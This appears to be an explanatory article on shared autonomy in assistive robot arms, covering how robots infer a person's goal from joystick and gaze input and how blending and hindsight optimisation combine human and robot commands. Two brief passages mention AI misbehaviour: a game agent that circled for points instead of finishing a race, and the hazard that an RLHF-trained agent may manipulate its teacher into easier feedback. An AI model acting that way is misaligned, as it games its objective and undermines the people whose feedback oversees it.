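# Shared autonomy and value alignment: how robots and software agents learn from human feedback what people want

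## What shared autonomy is and where human feedback enters

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system both contribute actions to the same task. It is used in robot arms for disabled people, surgical robots, manipulators in space and cars that do part of the driving. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025) trace the research back more than 40 years and estimate that it now produces hundreds of new methods a year. In many of these systems, the machine guesses what the person wants, mainly from the person's own behaviour, and acts on that guess.

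Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups on a table. The joystick has two axes, but the arm's hand can move in three directions and also rotate, so the person cannot control all of its motion at once. They have to switch between modes, each of which connects the joystick to a different set of motions. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a feeding experiment with this kind of set-up, using a Kinova MICO arm, a two-axis input and three modes. Users said that orienting the fork and getting it near the food took the most time, and that help with this part was the most valuable. A robot with a camera can give similar help with the cups, because it can locate both and plan a path to either. The missing information is which cup the person wants, and if the cups are side by side,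 the first seconds of steering are consistent with both.

### Between teleoperation and full autonomy

In teleoperation a person commands every motion of a distant machine, while a fully autonomous machine would choose a cup and fetch it without an operator. Engineers looked for something in between because neither approach would work for some jobs. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for cases where nobody can steer by hand, such as when communication delays are long. The operator gives a high-level command, such as a goal, and an automatic routine carries it out. Hagenow and colleagues, whose history this paragraph follows, write that people soon used "supervisory control" loosely for many kinds of teleoperation.

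The term "shared control" dates from the early 1970s, when it was used in work on an autonomous control subsystem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Those systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and acted accordingly. Present-day systems still do mostly the same things. Writers of the time contrasted shared control with traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns. The term "shared autonomy" entered robotics nearly twenty years later. One of its earliest uses was for ROTEX, a space robot experiment run by the German aerospace centre DLR in the early 1990s, in which the robot handled fast, local sensor feedback by itself, for instance while turning a shaft.

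Some researchers have tried to distinguish between the two names. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve "shared autonomy" for designs in which the robot adapts its own level of autonomy. Hagenow and colleagues find so much overlap in practice that they treat the names as synonyms, and readers can do the same without missing much.

The autonomous part of these systems has changed a great deal since ROTEX. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 system inferred which object the person was reaching for and assisted along a good path to it. *SAPS* (2026) blends the person's commands with the output of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motions. Even with stronger autonomy, the person is still needed. Hagenow and colleagues called such generative policies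 brittle in 2025, and a policy that has learned several good ways to do a task may need a person to choose among them.

### The loop

In the two-cup example, one pass through the loop takes a fraction of a second. The person's push on the stick is the signal. Inference turns it into a probability for each cup. Arbitration, the rule that determines how much the executed action follows the person and how much it follows the machine, then selects one motion, and the arm executes it. The person sees where the arm went and eases off, pushes harder or pulls back, which provides the next signal. Learning is slower. Over many reaches, the system revises its model of this person or its own way of moving. Javdani and colleagues describe the same loop without the learning step, with user and robot both observing the new state before each acts again.

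The signal can come from a joystick or another source. Of the papers Hagenow and colleagues counted, 54 used joysticks and other direct control devices, 44 used haptic devices (which press back on the hand), and 30 had the person move the robot physically. Another 23 used physiological signals such as muscle activity, and only 4 used language.

Javdani and colleagues give two reasons why designers often don't ask users to state their goal. First, goals frequently form a continuum, such as where exactly to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and people cannot state a point on a continuum precisely. Second, they cite earlier studies in which requiring explicit communication made the collaboration less effective. So the push on the stick is both a command to the arm and evidence about the goal.

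The steps depend on one another. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) notes that higher confidence in the inferred intent typically brings more assistance. A confident mistake therefore brings more assistance towards the wrong cup. The person can correct this only after noticing it, which is presumably why *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) lists communication, alongside intent detection and arbitration, among the mechanisms that shared-control systems commonly rely on.

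Human feedback changes the robot's estimate of the goal within a single reach, and over repeated reaches it can change what the robot optimises or how it behaves by default.

### Instruction, goal, preference, value

"What the person wants" can mean an instruction, a goal, a preference or a value. An instruction is what the person tells the machine to do, such as "bring me the cup". A goal is the outcome the person is pursuing right now, such as getting hold of the left-hand cup. A preference ranks one way of acting or one outcome above another. For example, the person may want the arm to go around the laptop rather than over it, even if that takes longer. A value is a lasting standard, broader than any one goal or preference, by which the person judges outcomes and conduct. Someone who uses an assistive arm may care about doing things for themselves, which affects how much help they welcome.

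A machine aligned with one of these can fail at the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) illustrates the problem with instructions using King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which circled for points and never finished the race. In the cup example, the instruction doesn't even specify which cup. A machine aligned with the goal, which is close to what Gabriel calls expressed intentions, would bring the right cup but might carry it over the laptop.

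Alignment with preferences would also account for the laptop. A table in *Position* (2024), a review of work on human-AI alignment, gives the usual behavioural version, in which the agent does what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer. But behaviour is a doubtful guide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has got used to), and that someone may click a link without benefiting from it. A person who keeps the arm away from the laptop may care strongly about the laptop, or may just find it easier to push the joystick that way.

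In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. In their example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs it to be open, which matters only as a means, and wants it to allow intimacy, which is a value. Both criteria shape the choice, and an observer who sees only which restaurant the person picked cannot tell which criterion is the value. Klingefjord and colleagues instead had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what mattered to them in particular situations.

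*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about values but are not the proper target of alignment. Standard training methods do not distinguish between the two. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial liking.

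Robotics has mostly focused on goals, though a growing body of work addresses preferences. The term "value alignment" can mislead here, because it is sometimes used for learning preferences. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) describes robotic assistance as a value alignment problem in which the robot must also find and carry out the human's preference. Its examples, how somebody sets a table or loads a dishwasher, are preferences in the terms above, and a robot could learn all of them without learning what its owner values.

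### The goal as a hidden state

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. A reward function scores states or actions and represents what the person wants. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. In the cup example, a crude reward function might give ten points when the hand closes on the left cup and subtract one for every second that passes. A belief is the machine's probability distribution over the goals or reward functions the person might have. Before the person touches the stick, the machine might assign each cup a probability of 0.5.

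A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- observations whose probabilities depend on the state;
- a reward or cost.

Javdani and colleagues treat the person's goal as the hidden part of the state. The state then consists of the arm's position and the cup the person wants. The robot can measure the position, but it has to infer the cup from the joystick commands, which are its observations. A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so the robot can act before it is sure which cup it is. If both cups are at the far end of the table, moving forward helps whichever one the person wants.

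To achieve this, Javdani and colleagues assume that the person's goal is fixed and that the robot's help does not change the person's goal or actions, so the system must do all the inference. Even so, enough researchers have adopted the approach that *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Shared Autonomy Applications* (Shaldambayeva, Zhumakhanova and colleagues, 2025) reviews it as a literature of its own. In a related model, the assistance game, the person is a second player and the only one who knows the reward function.

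### How a push becomes evidence

To update its belief from a push on the stick, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. The person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over all the options a′ the person could have picked, including a. The rationality parameter β is zero or greater. Suppose the person wants the left cup, a push to the left has reward 1, a push to the right has reward 0, and β is 1. The probability of a push to the left is then e / (e + 1) ≈ 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73. On this model, the person pushes the wrong way about one time in four.

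Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 6 and 5 would also give 0.73. If β is 0, the person chooses at random and the probability falls to 0.5; if β is 3, it rises to 0.95. A robot that assumes too high a β will treat a twitch of the hand as strong evidence, while one that assumes too low a β will stay uncertain even after the person has made the goal clear. No one can recover β from choices alone, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

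The model is popular because it tolerates mistakes and gives a probability for every option. Javdani and colleagues report that many successful shared-autonomy systems predict goals with a method from the same family, maximum entropy inverse optimal control, which assumes that the user approximately optimises a cost function, with some randomness. People also make systematic errors that no value of β captures, which is one reason why their behaviour does not establish what they value.

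### Learning from feedback

Over a longer period, the same kind of evidence can teach the machine an objective or a new way of acting. The person supplies either behaviour, such as a demonstration or a correction, or a judgement, such as "this reach was better than that one". An algorithm then either adjusts the policy directly or fits a reward model, a learned reward function that matches the feedback as closely as it can, and trains the policy to score highly on it. The person then responds to the new policy's behaviour. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the method is appealing because designers find it hard to write down a reward function for a household robot, and agents exploit the loopholes in the ones they do write. Developers of language models use the method at scale, with paid labellers who compare answers.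 One of its known hazards is that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods that do not need the person to be present continuously. In shared autonomy the person is present throughout, and much of the feedback is a by-product of trying to get the cup. This feedback is plentiful and takes little extra effort to give, but it is harder to interpret than an answer to a question because the person was not trying to teach anything.

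### How much testing stands behind the methods

Many of the methods have had little testing on people. Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics venues for papers from 2020 to 2024, found 405, and kept 195 after screening. Of those, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user evaluation or an informal demonstration by the authors. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10. The survey's histogram, which groups participant counts in bins of two, appears to put 63 papers in the lowest bin, so more than 41 papers may have had almost no testing on people.

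Ten participants can be enough to show that a method helps if the effect is large and each person tries both versions. Some of the small studies also recruited experts such as surgeons, who are hard to find in large numbers. But ten people are too few to learn much about how users differ, which matters for any system meant to learn what a particular person wants. Newman trained a model on gaze and joystick data from a group and found that its performance varied widely between participants. Most of the surveyed experiments also took less than an hour.

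The sample may make the field look better or worse than it is, because it leaves out the main conference on human-robot interaction. Hagenow and colleagues acknowledge that shared-autonomy work appears there regularly, and one would expect it to include more careful user studies.

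## Inferring the person's goal from their commands

A robot usually turns joystick commands into a probability for each cup by starting with a fixed list of candidate goals and a model of how a person with each goal would steer. After every command, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that fit the command and lower the probability of the others. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, 22 use some form of intent or goal inference, and the number of such papers per year is growing.

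If x is the arm's position, u the person's command and g a goal, the update at time t is:

P(g | u₁…uₜ) = P(uₜ | xₜ, g) · P(g | u₁…uₜ₋₁) / Σ P(uₜ | xₜ, g′) · P(g′ | u₁…uₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every goal g′ on the list, so the probabilities always add up to one.

Suppose the two cups are equally likely at first and the person pushes the stick forwards and slightly left. Let the log-likelihood of that push be −0.2 if they want the left cup and −1.2 if they want the right. The likelihoods are 0.82 and 0.30, so the belief in the left cup becomes 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73. A second identical push brings it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. Each push multiplies the odds in favour of the left cup by e, about 2.7, because the two log-likelihoods differ by 1.

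Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the commands are independent given the goal, which they rarely are. A person who holds the stick to the left for a second has made one decision, but a system that updates 50 times a second counts it as 50 pieces of evidence. The system therefore has to give each command very little weight, or its belief will reach near-certainty before the person has had time to react.

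### Where the likelihoods come from

Javdani and colleagues take their model of the person from work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on maximum entropy inverse optimal control. Each goal has a cost function, and the probability of a whole sequence of positions and commands, ξ, falls exponentially with its total cost:

P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ))

A sequence that costs 1 more is thus about 2.7 times less likely. Ziebart showed that this form minimises the worst-case error in prediction. The difficulty is the normalising constant, which requires a sum over every sequence the person might have produced. Because costs add up step by step, an algorithm can avoid listing the sequences and work backwards from the end of the task instead:

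Q(x, u) = C(x, u) + E[V(x′)]

V(x) = −log Σ exp(−Q(x, u))

P(u | x, g) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

Each goal has its own Q and V. Q is the cost of giving command u now plus the expected cost of everything after it, and x′ is the arm's next position. V is the soft value function, which counts every command but gives more weight to those with lower Q. An ordinary value function would use only the lowest Q. If only two commands are possible, with Q equal to 1 and 2, V is 0.69 and the commands have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

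This recursion gives exact answers when the sets of positions and commands are finite, but it is intractable for an arm, which moves continuously. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation from Dragan and Srinivasa, who replaced the cost around the best path with a quadratic. If the curvature of that quadratic is constant, the ordinary value functions can replace the soft ones. The log-likelihood of a command is then minus the extra cost it incurs over the best available command. In the two-cup case, the push had an extra cost of 0.2 for the left cup and 1.2 for the right.

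The cost function is also simple. Every step costs a fixed amount while the hand is far from the target, and within a set distance the cost falls linearly to zero. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because users moved fast and steadily at a distance and slowed down to line up the hand. It gives the value function a closed formula, so inference and assistance can run at 50 Hz on a real arm. They wrote the cost function by hand and call it a baseline. It leaves out obstacles, so if a person steers right to get around a laptop on the way to the left cup, the system will count the detour as evidence for the right cup.

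### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

Many earlier methods inferred the person's goal only from where the movement started and where it had got to, ignoring the commands in between. This shortcut is reasonable when the person produces all of the motion. In shared autonomy the robot produces some of it, so the shortcut counts the robot's own motion as evidence of the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes this self-confirmation error as positive feedback.

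Suppose the robot's belief that the person wants the left cup is 0.6, so it drifts left while the person pushes straight ahead, favouring neither cup. The robot's hand has now moved forwards and to the left, which looks like a reach for the left cup. The belief rises, the robot drifts further left, and the belief rises again.

Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying only the probabilities of the person's inputs, each calculated for the arm's position when the person gave it. The position matters because the same push can mean different things in different places, but how the arm got there does not affect the belief. If pushing forwards is equally good for reaching either cup, the belief stays at 0.6.

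This fix is only partial. With the cost function above, probability shifts to any target that the hand stays close to, so a robot that has carried the hand up to the left cup can keep raising the probability of that cup while the person does nothing. *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni) describes a variant, used in the HARMONIC data set of teleoperation recordings, that scores each command relative to giving no command. Under that rule, the robot's belief doesn't change while the person is idle, wherever the arm is. The drawback is that the system learns nothing when someone lets go of the stick, although that person may well be content with where the arm is heading.

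### When steering cannot separate the goals

Even if the robot interprets the joystick perfectly, it sometimes can't tell which cup the person wants. The problem is limited because the person's commands tend to become informative just when the robot needs to choose. While the cups are far away, moving forward helps with either one. Near the cups, the robot must move in a different direction for each, but the person also pushes the joystick differently depending on which cup they want.

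In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni (2022) prove a version of this for two goals. If the person follows the noisily rational model, the chance that they miss the best command shrinks exponentially as mistakes get worse. With five possible commands, that chance is at most 35% when every alternative is at least 2 units worse than the best one, and under 3% when the gap is at least 5. The expected loss from the robot's help therefore goes to zero, provided the loss from the worst possible mistake doesn't also grow exponentially.

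The proof assumes that the person is free to give the best command, but a joystick with several modes prevents this. The best motion might combine moving forwards, moving left and rotating, but the person has to command these one at a time. While they push forwards, the robot could already be moving sideways and turning the hand if it had identified the cup they want. Yet the person may steer as well as the interface permits and still give no clue about which cup that is. Aronson and Admoni attribute the problem to the constraints that the system puts on the user, so a better model of the user's errors would not help.

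### Gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. In a sandwich-making study that Aronson and Admoni cite, glances at the target accompanied 87% of reaches. The link is weaker when people control a robot, because they spend much of their time watching it.

Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni measured how well gaze reveals a person's goal, using HARMONIC recordings of people who steered a robot arm by joystick to spear one of three marshmallows. Only 16% of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one thing) fell on a marshmallow, and in 10% of trials nobody could identify any such fixation. For each marshmallow, they trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, on the order in which people looked at the tool, the robot and the food. Over 64 successful trials without assistance, the gaze models identified the right marshmallow 67% of the time, compared with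 58% for counting glances, 53% for the joystick model and 33% expected from guessing.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the test participants were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell to 59% (38 of 64 trials), compared with 34 of 64 for the joystick. The recordings also come from trials where the robot gave no help, so they cannot show what happens when the robot acts on a glance.

Aronson and Admoni tested that with 12 participants, who controlled a real robot arm in the laboratory from home over a video link. They designed the task so that inferring the goal from the joystick would fail. The hand started midway between two cups whose handles pointed in different directions. People generally began by moving the hand forwards and tilting it level, which both cups required. The sideways movement and rotation that distinguished the cups came later, so the early commands didn't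 show which cup a person wanted. Each participant did four trials with predictions from the joystick, four with predictions from gaze and four with both. The system combined the two predictions by multiplying their probabilities for each cup and rescaling the results.

Gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of the 47 merged trials, later in 9 and not at all in 17. The 21 early trials were significantly shorter than the joystick-only trials and needed less joystick input. The arm also started to move sideways earlier in those trials, while its forward motion stayed the same, as the analysis of the two-goal case predicts. But the researchers selected these trials by what happened during them, and a person who looks straight at the cup may simply be having an easier time. The 47 merged trials together were no faster than the joystick-only trials, and users did not rate them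 higher. The study is good evidence that an early, correct glance helps, but it does not show that adding an eye tracker improves the system.

Gaze alone was worse than the joystick. The system detected no glance at either cup in about a third of the trials, but misread glances did more harm than undetected ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. To steer away without a collision, the person had to watch the hand and the cup next to it, which the system took as confirmation that they wanted that cup. Participants found the mistake almost impossible to correct, and some gave up and changed their goal.

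This is the self-confirmation error again. Conditioning only on the person's inputs does not prevent it, because the robot's motion caused the person's glances. In principle a joystick can have the same problem, since people also push it to correct the robot, but a corrective push usually points away from the wrong goal, whereas a worried glance is directed at it.

Merging the signals lets the person correct a wrong guess, though it may take several commands. Suppose a stray glance gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.9, while the joystick input favours neither cup. With pushes like those in the two-cup example, the person needs three to make the left-hand cup the more likely goal again, with a probability of 0.69.

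Other designs require people to look on purpose. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) distinguishes implicit gaze, which a system uses to predict intent, from explicit gaze, which the person uses to deliberately select an object or a direction. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) adds a confirmation step. In a virtual-reality simulation of lunar work, operators looked at a target and confirmed it, and the robot then grasped and placed the object by itself. This was much faster than steering with a joystick, and operators reported a lower workload, but they placed objects more precisely with manual control. Confirmation deals with stray glances because the person states the goal and the system no longer has to infer it, but the person can state only goals that the interface allows them to select.

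### Getting more informative commands

A robot could also try to make the person's next command more revealing by moving the arm to a place where the best command for one cup differs as much as possible from the best command for the other. Javdani and colleagues describe this option but decide against it, because earlier studies suggested that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers, and because a detour to gather information delays the task. Their system never gathers information on purpose, because they assume the person will keep steering anyway.

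In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) change the control mode rather than move the arm. If the two cups are side by side at the same height, a sideways movement is much better evidence of which one the person wants than a vertical movement. When the person presses a button to ask for help, the algorithm simulates a movement in each direction along every axis and projects how the belief about the person's goal would change. An axis scores highly if moving along it would make one goal highly probable, open a wide gap between the two leading goals and produce large differences among all the goals, both immediately and further ahead. The algorithm then switches to the mode whose axes have the highest total score.

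Eight people tried this on a six-axis arm, with a two-axis joystick and with a headrest containing three switches. They reached for one of five objects, or poured out a cup and then put it down in one of two places. With the head switches, the algorithm significantly reduced the number of button presses. With the joystick, it reduced manual mode changes, but the presses needed to request help offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials (92.5%) with the algorithm and 94 of 96 (97.9%) without it. With so few people, the lower success rate may be noise.

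The study also leaves some doubt about why the presses fell. If better inference was the reason, the robot should have taken a larger share of control, since its share rose with its confidence. But its share was 0.27 with the algorithm and 0.25 without, not a significant difference. Jumping straight to a useful mode, instead of cycling through seven with one switch, might explain much of the drop.

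### Where inference breaks down

Inferring the goal takes longer when the possible goals are close together. If a typical push has log-likelihoods of −0.2 and −0.3 for two neighbouring cups, the robot needs 22 pushes to reach a belief of 0.9, compared with three for the well-separated cups. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, the bites of food lay close together on a plate. A comparison system that waited for a confident prediction before assisting took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its threshold, and it assisted only 31% of the time. Their own system began helping before one goal was clearly the most likely. It used hindsight optimisation, which plans as if the uncertainty about the goal were about to be resolved.

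A goal missing from the list is a worse problem, because the system's belief doesn't reveal it. Suppose the person wants a bowl that the system does not know about, and each push has a log-likelihood of −3 for the left cup and −4 for the other. Neither cup explains the push well, but Bayes' rule depends only on the difference between them. The belief in the left cup therefore rises to 0.73, then 0.88, and the robot helps more and more confidently towards the wrong object. A system could detect this by checking how poorly its best goal explains the commands, which the normalised belief hides. Hagenow and colleagues call for robots that can identify goals nobody specified and defer to the person when unsure. Farhadi and colleagues note that learned classifiers also struggle with intentions outside their training data.

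Large pretrained models may help fill in the list of candidate goals. Hagenow and colleagues found that methods based on large language models began to appear in shared autonomy in 2024, mostly to specify high-level tasks or to infer intent from what people say. A vision-language model that named every object in view could add the bowl, but it would also add the spoon, the napkin and the salt, and each extra candidate makes the person's goal harder to infer.

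People also change their minds. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal is fixed, so old evidence keeps its full weight. If a person pushes ten times towards the left cup and then switches to the right one, it takes ten opposite pushes just to make the two cups equally likely again. The standard remedy is to assume a small probability that the goal changes at each step. With a 5% chance of switching, the belief in the left cup levels off at about 0.97 instead of approaching 1, and three opposite pushes are enough to put the right cup ahead.

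Gopinath and Argall compared such methods in 500 simulated trials with three to five goals and frequent changes of goal. A predictor that kept its full memory was right 59% of the time. Recursive Bayesian updating that allowed for goal changes was right 87% of the time. Their new method, which also gradually returns to treating all goals as equally likely when the person stops giving commands, did equally well. The simulated user steered noisily in a straight line towards each new goal, which made its goals much easier to infer than those of a real person who hesitates.

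The people who most need an assistive arm often give it the least informative input. Someone who operates three switches with their head produces short, discrete movements, with pauses to change modes or rest. Muscle and brain signals carry little information per second, are noisy, and vary between people and over time in the same person. Farhadi and colleagues call this the primary challenge in inferring intent, and recommend combining several signals and calibrating the system to each user. The gaze experiment suggests caution about combining signals, because a second signal that sometimes points strongly to the wrong goal can do as much harm as good.

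## Combining the person's commands with the robot's

Once the robot has a belief about which cup the person wants, it still has to choose a motion while the person is pushing the stick. The simplest way to combine the person's command with the robot's is to average them. Hagenow and colleagues found that 32 of 195 papers blend inputs, more than use any other approach except optimisation.

### Policy blending

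Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, gave this approach its standard form. If U is the motion the person commands and P is the motion the robot predicts they want, the arm executes:

(1 − α) · U + α · P

The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does, and can change from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

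One simple measure of confidence is the distance to the predicted goal. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), the conference version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm and the hand is 10 cm from the left cup, c is 0.75. Suppose the designer sets α equal to c. The person pushes straight ahead, (0, 1), where the first number is sideways motion and the second is forward motion. The robot heads for the cup along (−0.6, 0.8). The arm then moves along (−0.45, 0.85), much closer to the robot's choice than to the person's.

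The formula also covers methods whose inventors described them differently. A force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles amounts to blending with a constant α. When a robot takes over the grasp once the hand is close, that amounts to blending with an α that jumps from 0 to 1.

A designer still has to decide how steeply α should rise with the robot's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if α stays small even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if α is large even when it is unsure. Earlier studies had disagreed about which people prefer. Users with a complex planning problem in simulation preferred to click on a goal and leave the rest to the robot, while users in another study preferred to grasp objects manually. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people steer a robot arm with their own body movements to grasp the farther of two objects, and examined how aggressiveness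 interacted with how hard the task was and whether the robot predicted correctly. People preferred aggressive help on hard tasks and were split on easier ones, which partly reconciles the earlier results.

They also proved that, with some odd exceptions, blending cannot hold the arm in one place regardless of what the person does. The main exception is a robot that always pushes in exactly the opposite direction to the person, with a weight that makes the two pushes cancel. If both push equally hard, that weight is 0.5.

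Choosing α is hard because a value that works in one situation can fail in another. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) simulated a robot that replayed a fixed path and an operator who pushed away from any obstacle that came too close. Maeda then moved the obstacle into the path. The largest α that still let the operator avoid a collision was 0.1 for one position of the obstacle and 0.6 for another, so an α tuned for the second position would have caused a collision in the first.

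Maeda's alternative uses a movement primitive instead of an explicit weight. This motion rule keeps pulling the arm towards the goal from wherever the person has pushed it. Eleven people tried this with a simulated mobile robot. They performed about as well as with plain teleoperation and often intervened more than 60% less.

### Where averaging fails

Blending is least useful at the start of a reach. A system that uses the distance measure gives no help until the hand is within D of an object, and one that requires the belief in some goal to pass a threshold gives none while belief is spread across several goals. Yet moving forwards at that stage would help the person reach either cup.

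A more dangerous failure occurs when the person and the robot have good but different plans. Suppose a vase stands between the hand and the cup. The person steers to its left, along (−1, 1), and the robot steers to its right, along (1, 1). Either motion is safe, but with α at 0.5 the arm moves along (0, 1) and hits the vase.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces this failure to an assumption built into the average. In his more general rule, the robot chooses the most probable motion given safety, efficiency and agreement with the person's command. This rule reduces exactly to a weighted average if the probability of the robot's motions forms a single bell curve around one best motion and the penalty for disagreeing with the person grows with the square of the distance. A narrower bell curve gives the robot more weight.

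So a blending system in effect assumes there is only one good way to move. With two ways around the vase, the curve has two peaks, and the average falls in the dip between them. Trautman proposes keeping both peaks until the person gives a command. If the person pushes left, the left-hand route becomes the best compromise, and the robot helps the person follow it.

### Hindsight optimisation

In blending, the robot usually settles on one goal and then decides how much to help. Javdani and colleagues instead model the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and have the robot choose the motion with the lowest cost averaged over all the possible goals.

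Let b(g) be the belief in goal g, x the arm's position and a the motion the robot is considering. If the robot knew the goal, the motion would cost C_g(x, a) now, and the rest of the task would cost V_g(x′) from the new position x′. The total is:

Q_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + V_g(x′)

But the robot doesn't know the goal. To find the truly best motion, it would have to consider every command the person might give next, the belief that each command would produce, its own best reply to that belief, and so on to the end of the task. This is intractable. Hindsight optimisation replaces all of it with one assumption, that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after the present step. From then on it would pay V_g(x′) with probability b(g), so the expected total becomes:

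Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

The robot picks the motion that makes this sum smallest. Each Q_g comes from a planning problem with a known goal, which is much easier to solve. The estimate is optimistic because a robot that knows the goal can do at least as well as one that has to guess.

Two further choices make the method practical on a robot arm. Javdani and colleagues add a cost for deviating from the person's command, equal to the squared difference between the executed motion and the one the stick alone would have produced. They also make an assumption that sounds odd for shared autonomy: the person will let go of the stick and the robot will finish the task by itself. This gives V_g in a closed formula and means that errors in the model of the person affect only the belief, not the planning.

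In the two-cup example, put the hand at (0, 0), the left cup at (−1, 1) and the right cup at (1, 1). After one push, the beliefs are 0.73 and 0.27. With a fixed cost per step, the remaining cost for each cup falls fastest in a straight line towards it. The cups are equally far away, so the average direction is:

0.73 · (−1, 1) + 0.27 · (1, 1) = (−0.46, 1)

The forward parts add up and the sideways parts mostly cancel. To a first approximation, the arm executes the person's command plus a push along this direction. A blending system with a threshold of 0.8 would give no help, because the belief in the left cup is only 0.73. A second push raises that belief to 0.88. Blending then begins, and the hindsight method's help turns further left, along (−0.76, 1).

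The two methods look more alike once the hand is level with the cups and halfway between them. The directions are then (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their probability-weighted average is (−0.46, 0). The strength of the help equals the difference between the two probabilities, so it is zero when the cups are equally likely and grows as the robot becomes more confident, much as in blending.

Averaging costs instead of motions should also keep the robot from hitting the vase, because hitting it has a high cost whichever cup the person wants. But this works only if the cost functions include the vase. The cost functions used in the experiments left out obstacles, so the experiments did not test this advantage.

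The approximation leaves out the value of information. The formula treats the goal as if it will become known at the next step, so no action gets credit for revealing it. If the hand is halfway between the cups, the robot considers them equally likely and the person lets go of the stick, the robot stays still. A short question might settle the matter in a second or two, but the formula gives it no credit.

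### The grasping and feeding studies

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a test with 10 people who had experience in robotics but had not used the system before. Each participant picked up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table, once each with both methods, and half of them started with each method. One joystick moved the robot's hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Both systems used the same goal predictor. The blending system based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the start of a reach.

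People were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The researchers had also expected people to prefer it, but people did not. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, people gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. In a direct comparison from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9. Both results lean towards blending, but neither was statistically significant.

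People knew they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but they felt more in control with blending. One user noticed the gain in speed but still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. The gap was smaller when people were asked whether the robot did what they wanted, so some people got the motion they wanted but disliked not having commanded it.

The joystick recordings show how differently people used the robot's help. One participant who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only corrected its choice of object. This person never steered along one axis, because every object lay in the same direction on that axis and the robot always made that movement itself. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. One of them would not have wanted the robot's motion even if the robot had known the right object, which suggests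 that this person disliked how it reached. That participant was still faster with the robot's help.

These results come from three successful grasps by each person with each method, after a short training session. One participant disliked hindsight optimisation at first but slightly preferred it by the end. More practice might have changed other participants' minds too, though the study cannot show how many.

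In the feeding study, by contrast, people preferred hindsight optimisation. Javdani (2017) and co-authors recruited 23 people and compared it with three other methods of control, including the predict-then-act system that was seldom confident enough to help.

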